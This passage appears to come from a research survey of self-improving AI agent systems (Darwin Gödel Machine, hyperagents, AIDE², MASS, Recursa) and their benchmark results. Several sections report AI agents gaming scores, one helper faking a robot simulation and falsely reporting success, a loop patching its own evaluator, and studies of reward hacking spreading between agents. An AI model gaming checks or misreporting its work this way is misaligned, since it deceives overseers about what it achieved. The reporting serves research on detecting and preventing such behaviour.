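These scores weaken one of the main reasons to expect general ability to appear first in a group of agents. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues could say that no single model came close to having all the abilities they listed, and that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours. An agent that can quickly learn whatever skill a task requires has less need for a specialist. Newer models have also improved results on these games far more than teamwork has. Teamwork raised Sonnet 4.6's score to only 8.0% in Park and colleagues' experiment, while the later Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44% as a single model on ARC Prize's results page. The two tests differ in scoring and setup, but the gap between the scores is too large for those differences to matter much.

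The combination route is still possible. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and a narrow format. Astra could be very good at learning them and still have serious gaps in practical work. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not establish open-endedness either, because ARC Prize is still considering how to test open-ended innovation. Groups will remain useful for work that depends on separate access or must be finished quickly. But as single agents become more general, Ngo's account of many general agents working together fits these groups better than the patchwork account.

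Cheap models would be a good test of the patchwork account because they still have large gaps in ability. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. If a mixed group of such models matched GPT-6.2 Astra's score for less than $4,100, without any tuning for the games, that would be strong evidence that limited agents can combine into a more general system.

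## Agents that rewrite agent code: the Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents and AIDE²

Three recent systems do roughly what POET did with its walkers, but they vary AI agents' own code. The language model stays frozen, so any improvement has to come from the harness. All three ended with better agents than they started with. It is harder to tell whether they also became better at making improvements, but the hyperagents and AIDE² papers report experiments that test this fairly directly.

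### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change to its code was worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test and added a population, as in biological evolution. The system starts with one coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats four steps.

1. It draws a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
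2. The parent reads the log of its own attempt at a benchmark task and proposes one general improvement, such as a better editing tool.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can edit code. A child can score worse than its parent and still get in.

The draw in step 1 favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

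1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

This gives unpromising agents a chance to produce better descendants. The best agent on one benchmark descends from two agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents. A good idea can also fail the first time. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, point to two agents in the archive that tried to make file editing more precise. One solved 23.3% of its tasks and the other 40.5%.

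The archive is a multi-agent system only in a loose sense. Its members inherit code from one another and compete to become parents, but they never exchange messages or divide a task. Each run produces a single agent. Any gains therefore come from searching many designs and are not evidence that a team of agents works better than one.

### What 80 iterations achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has programming tasks in several languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the Polyglot tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for everything else. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

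The SWE-bench result deserves less trust now than it did in 2025. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first and last agents ran on the same model, so memorised answers alone would not produce a rise of 30 points. But the prompt for step 2, which Zhang and colleagues reprint in *Hyperagents*, also contained the benchmark's hidden tests for the task under discussion. Although the prompt limited the request to general improvements, the final score still comes from tasks that guided development.

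The Polyglot results are a cleaner measurement. On the 50 tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14.0% for the first agent to 38.0% for the best. On the full benchmark, most of which was new to the system, the first agent again scored about 14%, but the best agent scored only 30.7%. Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared, which is roughly what one would expect when a loop keeps the highest of many noisy scores, but the remaining gain is still large. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9%, although it had never seen those tasks.

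With some of the new features, the agent attempts a task several times and a model picks the best attempt. Part of the improved agents' advantage may therefore come from using more compute per task.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
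| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change could spoil every later change, and the system made no progress on Polyglot.

The version in which the first agent makes every change bears most directly on recursive self-improvement because its improver is fixed. Li and colleagues argue that it should have kept up with the full version if a fixed improver were enough, and it did not. That is reasonable, but the fixed improver still achieved most of the full version's gains, with 19 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on Polyglot. The two versions also worked on different agents, so the comparison is not a swap test.

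In the full system, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. This may mean that later agents edited code more carefully. However, the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents did modify themselves, so the choice of parents matters too.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving agents. One of its successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, weakens this assumption. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants, so an agent with an unremarkable coding score can still count as a good ancestor.

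On the ladder of claims, the Darwin Gödel Machine clearly produced a better product, subject to the doubt about compute. There is also some evidence that the result is repeatable, since three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, though these scores were on the development tasks. The evidence that it produced a better improver is only suggestive, because it rests on the gains not having obviously run out by iteration 80, whereas the fixed improver's gains levelled off early.

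### Hyperagents: an improver that can edit itself

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine looks for its next improvement by following a prompt that people wrote and that it cannot change. The system also depends on its test being a coding test, because an agent that improved at another task, such as writing poetry, would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

Jenny Zhang, who led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and colleagues addressed both problems in March 2026 with hyperagents. A hyperagent's improver can rewrite itself as well as the task agent. The improver can also read the code and results of every earlier agent in the archive, so agents can learn from others that are not their ancestors.

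The first hyperagent was very simple. Its task agent called the model once and returned the answer, and its improver had a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the median. The next table gives scores on test tasks. The maximum score on Polyglot and paper review is 1.

| Task | First agent | Best hyperagent (95% interval) | Same system with a fixed improver | Comparison |
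|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 0.084 | 0.267 (0.231–0.280) | | 0.307, Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 | 0.630, an existing AI reviewer |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.213 | 0.348, a standard reward |

On Polyglot, the editable improver brought no visible advantage over the older system, although hyperagents also had no features designed for coding.

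The jump from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement, because the first agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Guessing between "accept" and "reject" would score much higher. The existing AI reviewer's 0.630 is a better baseline, and it lies within the hyperagents' interval. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to these tasks by hand. It scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards, and neither difference from hyperagents was statistically significant. In effect, hyperagents adapted themselves to the tasks without that human engineering.

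The robot task is a better test of whether the agents learned something general. During the run, they designed rewards that taught a four-legged robot to walk forward. In the final test, they had to design a reward for raising its body as high as possible. Hyperagents nearly always found rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted system's rewards often only taught it to stand tall.

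Some changes to the improver resemble those a careful engineer would make. Hyperagents added a record of past scores and a memory for their own conclusions. In one run, version 55 predicted 63% of paper decisions correctly but was too harsh. Later changes overcorrected, and by version 66 the agent accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time. The improver recorded the mistake in its memory and wrote new rules with explicit thresholds for rejection.

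### Did hyperagents become better improvers?

To answer this, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each improver fixed while it produced new grading agents for 50 iterations, then measured how much the best of these agents outscored the starting agent on test tasks.

| Parts taken from earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
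|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Because only the improver is transferred, the experiment is very close to a swap test. The original and evolved improvers start from the same grading agent and have the same number of iterations. The evolved one does far better, although it had never worked on mathematics. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gains when Zhang and colleagues transferred them in the same way. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because an evolved improver may make more calls to the model in each iteration.

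The larger limitation is how poor the original improver was. The grading agent started at 0.0 because it, too, used the wrong format, and in most runs the original improver had not raised the agent's score after 50 attempts. The test therefore compares an improver that can get a broken agent working with one that usually cannot. This is a real difference in ability, but it is little evidence of whether a good improver can produce an even better one.

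Two further experiments suggest that the advantage shrinks as the agents get better. In the first, the improvers could keep changing over 200 iterations. Hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains are harder to make at higher scores, so even a small lead could matter. But if the gains compounded, one would expect the lead to grow over time, and the new hyperagents had nearly caught up.

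In the second experiment, an evolved improver that had looked powerful when it started from zero made only a modest gain when it started from ProofAutoGrader, a good human-built grading agent. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while the average size of the errors hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175.

Hyperagents have therefore reached the fourth step of the ladder (a better improver), at least for agents that start out very weak, but they have not reached the fifth (compounding).

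### AIDE²: eight days against two years

Weco AI, which builds AI research agents, announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Weco's September paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program, such as one that trains a model. It repeatedly writes a new version, sees a score and chooses which version to develop next, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent.

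Weco AI scored each research agent on machine-learning tasks, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and the design of harnesses for other agents. The research agent could see a public score while it worked. The outer loop kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score on private data, which the research agent never saw.

The research agent began as a stripped-down version of Weco AI's earlier agent, AIDE, and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The agent in the outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and was the company's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years. This production agent was also the baseline to beat.

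During the main run, a fixed improver made all the rewrites, and the improved research agents never replaced it in the outer loop. The run was therefore weak self-improvement in the terms used here. Weco AI calls it recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next one.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-tuned agent. Two more runs also made progress, with two and four accepted rewrites. Weco AI then tested the agents from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The ± figures are standard errors.

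| Benchmark | First agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming-contest optimisation | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: a physics-based weather model | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

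This is strong evidence of a better product, because the tasks were new and every agent worked under the same limits. The weather result is especially interesting because nothing like it had appeared during the run. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in all three attempts, while each of the other two found a comparable solution at most once.

The claim that the final agent beat two years of expert work needs some qualification. It practically tied with the human-tuned agent on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench was only about one standard error. Its clearest win was on ALE-Bench, but there the human-tuned agent did no better than the stripped-down agent that began the run, so two years of work had evidently not made it good at that kind of problem. The final agent can fairly be called at least as good overall and much better on some tasks.

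Each attempt was capped at $5 on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench and $15 on WeatherBench 2, so testing one agent on all three cost at most $875. The main run involved grading up to 99 rewritten agents on many tasks, several times each. Grading a rewrite cost far more than proposing it, so Weco AI used a cheap model for the inner loop and an expensive one for the outer loop.

### What the outer loop changed

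The first research agent always developed its highest-scoring program further. The final one divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes or aggressive rewrites, and gives more attempts to the strategies that do well. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on the best program so far, which helps when one line of work stops improving.

The other main change saved money by shortening the prompts. The first agent put the full history of its work into each request to the model, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run. With shorter prompts, a fixed budget can cover more attempts.

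The outer loop also tried several group designs, including majority votes among programs and separate populations that exchange members, and rejected them all. According to its analyses, the voting designs spent money on extra model calls that could have paid for more search. This is consistent with budget-matched tests in which a team did no better than a single agent. However, the rejected designs combined candidate programs, so they provide little evidence about agents that talk to one another.

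Not every change was useful. The final agent has a rule against choosing a program that got a high score by luck, but when Weco AI replayed the rule on the benchmark runs, it found that the rule had never changed a choice. The company also says that the evolved code is complex and that it does not know which parts produce the gains.

### Score-gaming and a repair to the evaluator

A loop that selects for high scores might select agents that raise scores without doing better work. The private data gave some protection against this. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were graded had improved the public score, so a loop that relied on that score could have accepted them.

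Weco AI also measured score-gaming on a kind of task that the loop had not used. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and they saw how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into real training code. They counted a program as gaming if it looked faster in isolation but, in the training code, crashed or lost more than half of its gain. The gaming rate was 55% for the first agent, 39% for the agent at step 47, 32% for the agent at step 85 and 39% for the human-tuned agent.

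There were only 38 cases, so these figures correspond to about 21 for the first agent, 12 for the final one and 15 for the human-tuned one. The fall during the run is probably real, but the lead over the human-tuned agent is only about three cases. The definition also covers programs that happened to suit the test, so the fall may partly reflect solutions that work in more settings. The final agent's instructions include a reminder that a private test will score its work, which could encourage such solutions.

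In one case, the loop changed its own evaluation. The scoring program for one task failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Weco AI regards the patch as a repair, which seems right, but part of the rise in the private grade may come from it. An agent that could fix a scoring program in this way might also be able to weaken one. The four outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence than the private grade.

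### The ignition test

Weco AI ran a swap test, which it calls the ignition test, to see whether an evolved agent would be better at improving agents than the human-tuned agent that produced it. The evolved agent from step 47 and the human-tuned agent each ran the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps. All six runs started with the step 47 agent as the one to be improved.

The evolved improver ended with an average grade of 0.780 and the human-tuned one with 0.782. The evolved improver got close to its final level in about 20 steps, while the human-tuned one took about 40, but with only three runs each, this difference could easily be chance. Weco AI draws no conclusion about which is better and says more runs would be prohibitively expensive. The grades also come from the loop's own selection tasks, so even a clear difference would need checking on outside benchmarks.

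The result is less disappointing than it may seem, because the evolved agent did about as well as a strong agent built by people at a job the loop had never selected it for. But AIDE² has reached only the first steps of the ladder: it has produced a better product and some evidence that the loop works repeatedly. In its July report, as quoted by Noqta, Weco AI wrote, "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system."

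The gains also showed signs of flattening. Two of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first six steps, and the other five came over the next 79. Between steps 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score rose clearly. The main run and both sides of the ignition test all ended with grades between 0.778 and 0.782. That may be close to the best this model can do on these tasks with this budget.

### Limits set by the frozen model

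The three systems could change different things, but people fixed the goal and the model in all of them.

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools, prompts and way of working | The model, the tasks and scoring, the choice of parents, the prompt that asks for improvements |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the improver, including memory and the number of model calls | The model, the tasks and scoring, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
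| AIDE², main run | The research agent's search method, memory and prompts | Both models, the tasks and budgets, the agent in the outer loop, the rule for accepting rewrites |

An invented example shows how a frozen model can limit even a good improver. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks, and the best possible harness would let the same model solve 60%. If each round of changes closes a quarter of the remaining gap, the score after n rounds is

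60 − 40 × 0.75ⁿ.

It reaches 30% after one round, about 51% after five and about 58% after ten. An improver that closes half of the gap each time reaches almost 59% after five rounds and 60% after ten. Although it is a much better improver, it is only two points ahead after ten rounds. The ignition test and the long hyperagent runs look somewhat like this, in that different improvers ended with similar scores.

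The Polyglot experiments suggest that the choice of model can matter as much as a long search for a better harness. After 80 iterations, the Darwin Gödel Machine had raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% with the original harness. The evolved harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Most of o3-mini's gain seems to have come from fixing problems that the Claude models did not have.

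But a harness can also limit a good model's performance. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the one evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine. The evolved harness raised this model's score more than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used to develop it. A better model can raise the limit on what a harness can achieve, so a new model may restart progress that had slowed.

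Weco AI found a case where the harness mattered more than the model. With a budget of $20 per attempt on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the evolved harness, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original harness. Price probably explains part of this, since Fable 5 costs more per token and the original harness used very long prompts. On MLE-Bench, the evolved harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

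None of these systems could remove the limit by training its model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script, but that would cost far more than editing a harness.

### Limits set by the evaluator

A fixed evaluator can also stop progress, even when the model could do better. Gains tend to shrink as agents improve, and small gains are hard to measure. An evaluator needs about 200 tasks per agent to separate success rates of 50% and 60% by two standard errors, and about 20,000 to separate 50% and 51%. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 tasks per agent during its run, so it would have missed many small improvements and accepted some changes that did nothing.

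AIDE² had the same problem. Several rejected rewrites fell short of the best grade by 0.004 to 0.007, which was within the noise. Wrongly accepting a rewrite does more damage than wrongly rejecting one, because the loop then builds on the wrong agent and compares every later rewrite with a grade that was partly due to luck.

Evaluators can also become too easy. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. In *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), also from Cambridge, the researchers report seeing this in their own long searches. They propose letting the evaluator evolve with the agents, and say this could also reduce the cost of the search.

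That might keep the search going, but the researchers would still need a fixed outside test to tell whether the agents had improved. Cambridge's own example shows that the choice of test can change which model leads. On two new coding benchmarks, GPT-5.5 leads on the one whose tasks were rewritten to prevent memorisation, and Claude leads on the one that measures whether the code is good enough to merge into a project.

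## A model trained on the joint work of its own copies

Systems that rewrite agent code leave the model itself unchanged, which probably limits how much they can improve. Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS), which researchers at UC Berkeley and Sakana AI released in October 2026, changes the model too. Copies of a model work as a team, and the researchers then train the model on the team's transcripts. This is the most direct attempt so far to turn coordination into self-improvement. After two cycles the model got more done per token, but much of the measured gain came from finishing more tasks and from using skills it already had.

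### How a cycle works

*Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, in a fixed coding harness. The model does the tasks, judges the results and designs the team's workflow, a set of written instructions that lists the team's members, what each must do and report back, and the order in which a coordinator calls on them.

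1. The model proposes a workflow for a research task, and copies of the model carry it out.
2. The model compares the result with the best one so far and keeps the new workflow if it prefers the new result. It uses its own comments to write the next workflow, and repeats this about ten times.
3. The researchers run the best workflow 18 times on each task. The model ranks the results in a tournament, and the top 15 transcripts become training data.
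4. The researchers train the model on what the coordinator and its helpers wrote, after removing the workflow from the coordinator's prompt. The trained model then takes over all three jobs, and the cycle starts again.

Because the prompt no longer contains the workflow, the model learns to organise a team without being told to. The earlier *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) trained several copies of a model for distinct roles, which makes their reasoning more diverse but requires training and running several models. MASS combines the roles in one model.

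The training material came from eight long tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as building a trading signal and writing a research report on it. Lee and colleagues held out three more tasks for testing. The first cycle used 119 transcripts, and the training took about 19 hours on six Nvidia H100 chips, not counting the search for workflows.

### What two cycles achieved

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the models' results on the held-out tasks, and the loop did not use their verdicts. The first-cycle model beat the original in 53.9% of judgments. The second-cycle model beat the original in 69.9% and the first-cycle model in 60.8%.

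The second cycle therefore seems to have gained more than the first, but chance could easily explain the difference. The first comparison used only 30 pairs of results, and the six judgments of each pair are repeated opinions about the same work. With 30 pairs, chance typically moves a win rate by up to 9 points, so the first cycle's 53.9% is not a clear gain. The new model was also ahead on only one of the three tasks. If the other comparisons were the same size, 69.9% is fairly good evidence of progress over two cycles, but not of accelerating progress.

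Lee and colleagues also ran the models on six public benchmarks, without giving them a workflow.

| Benchmark | Original | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench: scientific programming | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench: machine-learning research, 0–10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench, hard tasks: research projects, 0–1 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench: data modelling, 0–1 | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
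| Terminal-Bench 2.0: command-line tasks | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software issues | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

Scores rose more in the second cycle than in the first on MLR-Bench and AstaBench, and slightly less on ScienceAgentBench. Scores on the two coding benchmarks at the bottom of the table fell slightly. Two cycles give only two gains to compare, so even with precise scores, several more cycles would be needed to distinguish a trend from one good cycle.

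### Efficiency and ability

The headline result is that the final model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on the first four benchmarks. This efficiency is useful because the same budget allows more attempts, but it differs from ability. A model that gave the same answers in half as many tokens would double its score per token. On DSBench, the score itself rose by only 2%, so the model must have used at least 15% fewer tokens to reach a ratio of 1.2.

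On MLR-Bench the score did rise by half, but mainly because the model finished more often. A missing paper scores zero. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers with an average score of 3.07, and the final model delivered 50 with an average of 2.88:

31/60 × 3.07 ≈ 1.6

50/60 × 2.88 = 2.4

The extra papers may have been on harder tasks, so the lower average doesn't prove that quality fell. AstaBench shows the same pattern, with 91 reports delivered instead of 60 and a slightly lower average among those delivered. Finishing more work is an improvement, but if the final model delivered all 60 papers at its current quality, it would still score only 2.88 out of 10.

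None of the MLR-Bench runs used a helper agent, so teamwork during the test can't explain the gain there. On the private tasks, the model learned to use helpers. The original delegated work in 1 of 110 runs, the first-cycle model in 48 and the second-cycle model in 87. But the original delegated in all 110 runs when its prompt told it to organise a team. When the original and first-cycle models both received that instruction, the first-cycle model's win rate over the original dropped from 62.4% to 53.5%. Most of its advantage had come from delegating without being told to, which the original could already do on request. That source of improvement runs out once the model always delegates when it should.

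Lee and colleagues also found that training on team transcripts improved the model more than training on transcripts of one agent working alone. A student trained on 28.8 million tokens of team transcripts beat the original model in 68.3% of judgments, while a student trained on 42 million single-agent tokens beat it in 64.0%. But the team transcripts covered eight tasks and the single-agent ones only four. Four of the five tasks in the comparison were also training tasks for both students. On the fifth, the team-trained student scored 48.3%, the same as a student trained on 9.1 million single-agent tokens. Team runs also took about 2.4 times as many tokens to produce. The result is promising, but Lee and colleagues say that it is not a matched comparison.

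### Whether the model became a better improver

The best evidence comes from an experiment close to a swap test. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out two sets of workflows, one found by its own search and one by the first-cycle model's search. The first-cycle model's workflows gave the better result in 64% of comparisons. Since the original model carried out both sets, the difference must come from the workflows, and so from the loop that found them. However, the first-cycle model's training data came partly from eight of the 12 tasks, so some of its advantage may come from memorizing what worked.

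In a full swap test, the original and the first-cycle model would each produce a set of transcripts, the researchers would train a fresh copy of the original on each set, and an outside test would compare the two successors. Lee and colleagues do not report such a test. MASS is therefore a better improver in that it designs better workflows, at least on familiar tasks, but its ability to produce better successors is untested.

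The model also became a better judge by one measure. It agreed with the outside judges 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. But the outside judges can be wrong. In one robotics run, the simulated robot failed to push an object or move a lever. The coordinator asked for a revision, and a helper replaced the physics with code that moved things directly towards their goals. The helper then reported success on every kind of task, and the outside judges preferred this run to the original model's in five of six judgments.

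### When copies agree on an error

Every stage of MASS depends on one model, so a blind spot can pass from the worker to the judge and into the training data, even without any cheating. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a programmer agent that misunderstands a request and then writes both the program and its tests. The program passes the tests, though both are wrong. A separate tester helps only if it doesn't share the misunderstanding, and a copy of the same model may well share it.

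Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much copies share. They asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly, and collected 2.5 million answers. If N copies answer a question and someone averages the answers on a logarithmic scale, the expected squared error is

μ² + A + B/N.

Here μ is the model's overall bias, A is the variance of the error that all its copies share on a given question, and B is the variance between one copy's answer and another's. More copies shrink only the last term. For the typical model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance, which means that 30 copies were worth

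30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

independent answers. Teams of 30 reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate made the answers 93% less spread out and left the shared error almost unchanged, so the copies became far more unanimous and hardly more accurate.

These were small models answering questions without feedback, and agents that can run code or check a proof have an advantage. Mixing different models helps only partly. Teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies, but no mixed team beat the best model in it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two different models both got a question wrong on HELM, a large set of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models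 agreed on errors more often.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that training a model on its copies' majority answer often doesn't reinforce their mistakes. A training step combines lessons from many problems, and if the mistakes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. When a random share ε of the labels is wrong, the expected step is 1 − 2ε times the correct one, so with 30% wrong labels it is 0.4 times as large but points the same way. When the researchers instead flipped the same share of labels by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the step no longer pointed in the right direction.

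So all the copies can be wrong about the same question without spoiling the training, as long as their errors don't follow a pattern across questions. But some errors do follow a pattern. Every model that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested pulled its estimates towards about a million, and a judge that overrates reports that look complete would make a similar mistake on every research task. Even in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues, which used mathematics problems and a different kind of training from MASS, the model trained on true answers ended ahead. Longer runs carry a further risk, because a model can always agree with itself perfectly by giving the same answer to everything. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that training on majority votes kept pace with training on true answers at first, but could later make performance collapse.

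### Cheating that spreads through a team

Copies can also pick up bad methods from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems that each included one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited code that merely satisfied a test and allowed the agents to report the fault.

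Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. The main experiments used one OpenAI model, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

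Vaid did not train any models, so the study is not evidence that the habit becomes permanent. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit seems to have depended largely on the agent's context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

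Training could remove that protection, because a fresh copy would start with whatever the model had learned. Selection would make this worse if a loop used Vaid's problems and trained only on accepted work. Every correct solution fails the faulty test, so nearly all the training examples would be cheats, even if only 7% of the agents had cheated. How much this matters depends on how common such faults are. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes simulations of a model trained against a flawed checker. When half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, the model's acceptance rate rose while its accuracy fell. When a tenth were wrong, both measures improved throughout the run.

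*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the reverse path. It reports that agents that had learned to cheat in training passed the method to other agents, including stronger models, through code and shared memory. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat does lasting harm once it enters a training set. A direct test for MASS would be to plant a few cheats among the team transcripts, run another cycle, and measure how often the new model cheats when it works alone.

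An early warning is more likely to prevent cheating. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did if it was already labelled "accepted". Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests.

### Recursa: improving the notes instead of the model

In November 2026, Alibaba researchers released *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which also has copies of one model learn together but stores what they learn as text. The researchers kept the model and harness fixed and let agents rewrite a shared collection of instructions, skills and memories. They tested it on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. The benchmark contains the 9,288 files of a fictional law firm and counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion.

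The agents first study the files and write a guide to them. A lead learner then divides 150 training tasks by topic among several other learners. Each learner has agents attempt its tasks, works out why the agents failed, and edits the skills, keeping an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. The lead learner merges the results. In one test task, an agent had to find the latest deal with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from seeking other buyers. Before learning, the agent accepted only clauses with that heading. Afterwards it also looked for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", and found a later deal.

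Over five rounds of learning, the share of 100 test tasks solved rose from 30% to a high of 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to a high of 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. The next table gives the scores for every round, along with those for a version in which a single learner handled all the tasks.

| Round | DeepSeek, several learners | DeepSeek, one learner | Qwen, several learners | Qwen, one learner |
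|---|---|---|---|---|
| After studying the files | 33% | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 48% | 39% | 46% | 32% |
| 2 | 55% | 37% | 43% | 35% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 | 52% | 43% | 39% | 28% |
| 5 | 48% | 40% | 40% | 37% |

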